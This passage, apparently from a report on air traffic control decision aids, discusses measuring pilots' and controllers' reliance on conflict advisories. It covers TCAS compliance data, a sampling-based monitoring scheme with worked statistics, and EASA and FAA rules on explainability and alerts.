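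They often fall short. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a Eurocontrol report, used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They analysed 1,176 initial commands that lasted at least 8 seconds, and scored the pilots' responses in two ways:

| Scoring method | Followed after 8 seconds | Followed after 12 seconds |
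|---|---|---|
| Fixed target for climb or descent rate | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Target adjusted for what the aircraft could achieve | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The adjusted method gives the pilot 5 seconds to react and then assumes a standard acceleration, which changes the climb rate by about 483 feet per minute every second. Suppose that an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when the system commands a climb. After 8 seconds, the pilot has had 3 seconds to manoeuvre. With an allowance of 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data, the target is

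$$-1{,}000 + 3 \times 483 - 300 \approx 150 \text{ feet per minute}$$

A fixed target of 1,200 feet per minute would count the same pilot as failing to comply, even though the aircraft could not have climbed that fast in the time available.

Under the adjusted method, 55% of pilots followed the command properly and another 31.4% were moving in the right direction after 8 seconds, but too slowly, so at least 86% moved the right way. Anyone who reports a compliance rate for a new aid should therefore publish the scoring rule with it. Before this study, estimates of the share of commands that pilots did not follow ranged from 1% to 35%, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on a Eurocontrol survey of pilots.

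Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply. A pilot who trusts the system completely may react late and climb too slowly, while one who distrusts it may obey at once because the rule requires it. Compliance with a compulsory command is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat optional advice.

The same work does show that the industry can monitor reliance continuously. According to IATA's *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025*, the airline association worked with Eurocontrol and three airlines to add the adjusted method to its flight-data exchange. Participating airlines can compare their results and examine how pilots' responses vary with factors such as the length of the command and whether the autopilot was on.

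### Why a log cannot show trust

Suppose that a log shows a controller accepting a 15-degree turn 4 seconds after the advice appeared. At least four explanations fit that entry, and each needs different evidence:

| Why the controller accepted | What would help to establish it |
|---|---|
| Trusted the aid | Estimates of the aid's accuracy from the same controller in the same period |
| Had already chosen that turn | The controller's plan, recorded before the advice appeared |
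| Was too busy to look for another solution | The number of aircraft and amount of radio traffic at that moment |
| Followed a local rule or habit | The unit's procedures and interviews with its staff |

When a conflict is too urgent for the controller to record a plan first, a researcher could later replay the traffic to other controllers with the advice hidden and ask what they would do. Their answers would show whether the turn was an obvious choice, but not what the original controller was thinking.

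The aid may also recommend a turn that the controller has already told the pilot to make, because the radar has not yet registered it. A simple log might record this as a very fast acceptance or as a failure to respond. The software should therefore keep the instructions the controller gave in the minutes before each advisory.

### How controllers learn when to trust a tool

*Trustworthy AI*, the 2025 study of British controllers, supplies some of the information that logs don't record. The researchers observed work in two operations rooms and training sessions in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

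One controller described a tool that flagged many possible conflicts whenever they wanted an aircraft to climb. At least half of the alerts were false, so the controller had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another controller thought a tool was right about 90% of the time but took care in situations where it had misled them before. The researchers call these patterns the "contours" of trust. A controller may trust a tool fully in one situation and hardly at all in another, which a single trust rating would not show.

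Colleagues also influence how controllers rely on their tools. Controllers watch each other work, exchange tips and discuss why someone used a tool as they did. Groups that share a shift pattern, called *watches*, differ in how they use the same equipment. Procedures also support trust between controllers. Before an aircraft changes sectors, the two controllers agree on its heading and level, and failing to deliver it as agreed counts as bad controlling.

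A heatmap would therefore be only one of several influences on reliance. An experienced colleague's warning that the aid handles climbing aircraft badly may affect reliance more than the heatmap does. That warning could also be out of date, for example after a software update. The study does not compare controllers' beliefs with the tools' actual error rates, so it shows how controllers adjust their trust but not how accurately.

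Monitoring therefore involves comparing watches as well as individuals. If one watch rejects far more advice than another, the cause may be a shared habit rather than a difference in skill. Interviews are the quickest way to find out which.

### A monitoring scheme

An organisation that introduces a conflict-resolution aid could monitor reliance in five steps:

1. *Log each advisory.* The record should include the traffic, the advice, the heatmap exactly as it appeared and the software version.
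2. *Log the response and its timing.* The categories should be accepted, changed, rejected, no response and already acted. The log should also record whether the controller used a tool to check the advice.
3. *Judge a sample afterwards.* Reviewers run the advice through a simulator with the recorded winds and climb rates, using the ten-minute separation rule. They should not know how the controller responded, since that could influence their judgement.
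4. *Calculate accepted errors and rejected good advice separately.*
5. *Compare the results with limits set in advance.*

Reviewers should draw separate samples from accepted and rejected advice, because rejections may be rare. Suppose that controllers accept 9,000 of 10,000 advisories in a month and reject the rest:

| | Advisories | Reviewed | Wrong in sample | Estimated total wrong | Estimated total right |
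|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 400 | 600 |

Controllers accepted an estimated 90 of 490 wrong advisories (18%) and rejected 600 of 9,510 correct ones (6%). The 18% figure is very uncertain because it is based on only three accepted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the number of accepted errors is roughly 20 to 260, so the over-reliance rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%, even if the estimate for rejected advice is exact.

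The organisation could narrow this range by having the simulator screen every accepted advisory and send the suspicious ones to reviewers. Reviewers should still check a random sample of the rest, in case the simulator shares a fault with the aid. Relying on real losses of separation instead would miss many wrongly accepted advisories, because a controller who accepts a bad turn will often notice and correct it before the aircraft get too close.

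The limits should lead to specific actions:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A controller accepts advice that would have caused a loss of separation | Review the case immediately and search the log for similar advice |
| Accepted errors exceed the monthly limit | Investigate, and consider turning off the heatmap or the aid |
| Controllers reject more good advice | Look for changes in the advice, the traffic or local practice |
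| Controllers check advice less often, although its accuracy has not improved | Give them simulator practice that includes wrong advice |
| The model, heatmap method or airspace changes | Repeat the tests of the map and start new counts |

A monthly limit on accepted errors has to allow for chance. If there are normally 4 a month and they occur independently, a review triggered at 9 would be a false alarm about once every four years. If the true rate doubled to 8, the count would reach 9 in about 41% of months, so the organisation would typically notice within two or three months. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

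None of this shows whether the heatmap caused a change. To find out, the organisation could introduce the aid everywhere but add the heatmap to different units at different times, in random order. Comparing units with and without the heatmap in the same month helps separate its effect from changes in season, traffic and experience with the aid.

### How long a rare error takes to appear

Suppose that a fault produces wrong advice once in 10,000 advisories, and that a sector receives 50 advisories a day. On average, the error will appear once every 200 days. The chance of seeing it at least once in n advisories is

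$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 advisories, or 600 days. Learning how controllers respond takes longer still, because one case reveals little about how often they accept the error. Collecting 20 cases would take about 11 years in one sector, but only 100 days if 40 similar sectors pooled their records.

An individual controller cannot pool experience in this way. Someone who handles 2,000 advisories a year would see the error about once every five years, and has an 82% chance of not seeing it in a given year. The daily experience described in *Trustworthy AI* can teach controllers about a tool that raises false warnings every shift, but not about a fault this rare. They need to hear about it from the organisation and practise handling it in a simulator.

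None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in Allendoerfer and colleagues' larger sample led to an operational error. If alerts are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one error per 525 alerts, at 95% confidence.

### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made its definition of explainability more demanding. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier version, which called for "understandable and relevant information" on how an AI system reaches its results. The version quoted by Fennedy and colleagues (2025) adds that the information must be reliable, have the right level of detail and come at the right time. A heatmap that misrepresents the model would probably not meet the reliability requirement, and one that takes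 30 seconds to read may not meet the timing requirement.

EASA also separates *operational explainability*, for users such as controllers, from *development explainability*, for designers and auditors. Its 2024 concept paper placed explainability for development and for analysis after operations under AI assurance, and had a separate chapter on human factors. An attribution map could therefore help an engineer investigate a model without being suitable for a controller's screen.

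EASA then published a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported a three-month consultation and said the proposal would prepare the industry for requirements on AI that assists people and AI that teams up with them. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have, and that the required assurance also depends on their effect on safety.

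That proposal created a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the framework to existing aviation rules. Its list of affected regulations includes those on controller licensing and air traffic management. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, by September 2026, the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

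In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA set out what it expects on human reliance. The level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and people should have a workable role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, overriding the system and recovery. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

These principles do not require evidence of calibration. A developer could provide clear, accurate and timely explanations, train every controller and include an override button without measuring how often controllers accept wrong advice. The detailed specifications may require more for a particular aid, so a developer should agree with EASA on what evidence is needed before designing a trial.

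### The US rule for existing alerts

For conventional conflict alerts, an FAA rule quoted by Allendoerfer and colleagues requires controllers to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action". Unlike a TCAS command, an alert does not specify the action, so the controller must decide what is appropriate. The rule does not require evidence that controllers' trust matches the system's reliability. It governs how controllers respond to alerts rather than how developers demonstrate that AI is safe, so it is not a US equivalent of EASA's proposal.

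Allendoerfer and colleagues' recommendations come closer to addressing calibration. They urged the FAA to make reducing unnecessary alerts a top priority, because too many could make controllers less responsive and reduce their trust. They proposed alerts that become more prominent as a situation grows more urgent, and a "snooze" function that reactivates a suppressed alert if conditions change. They also recommended basing warning times on how quickly controllers can identify and resolve a conflict. These measures are meant to make warnings more informative, so that controllers have better reason to act on them.
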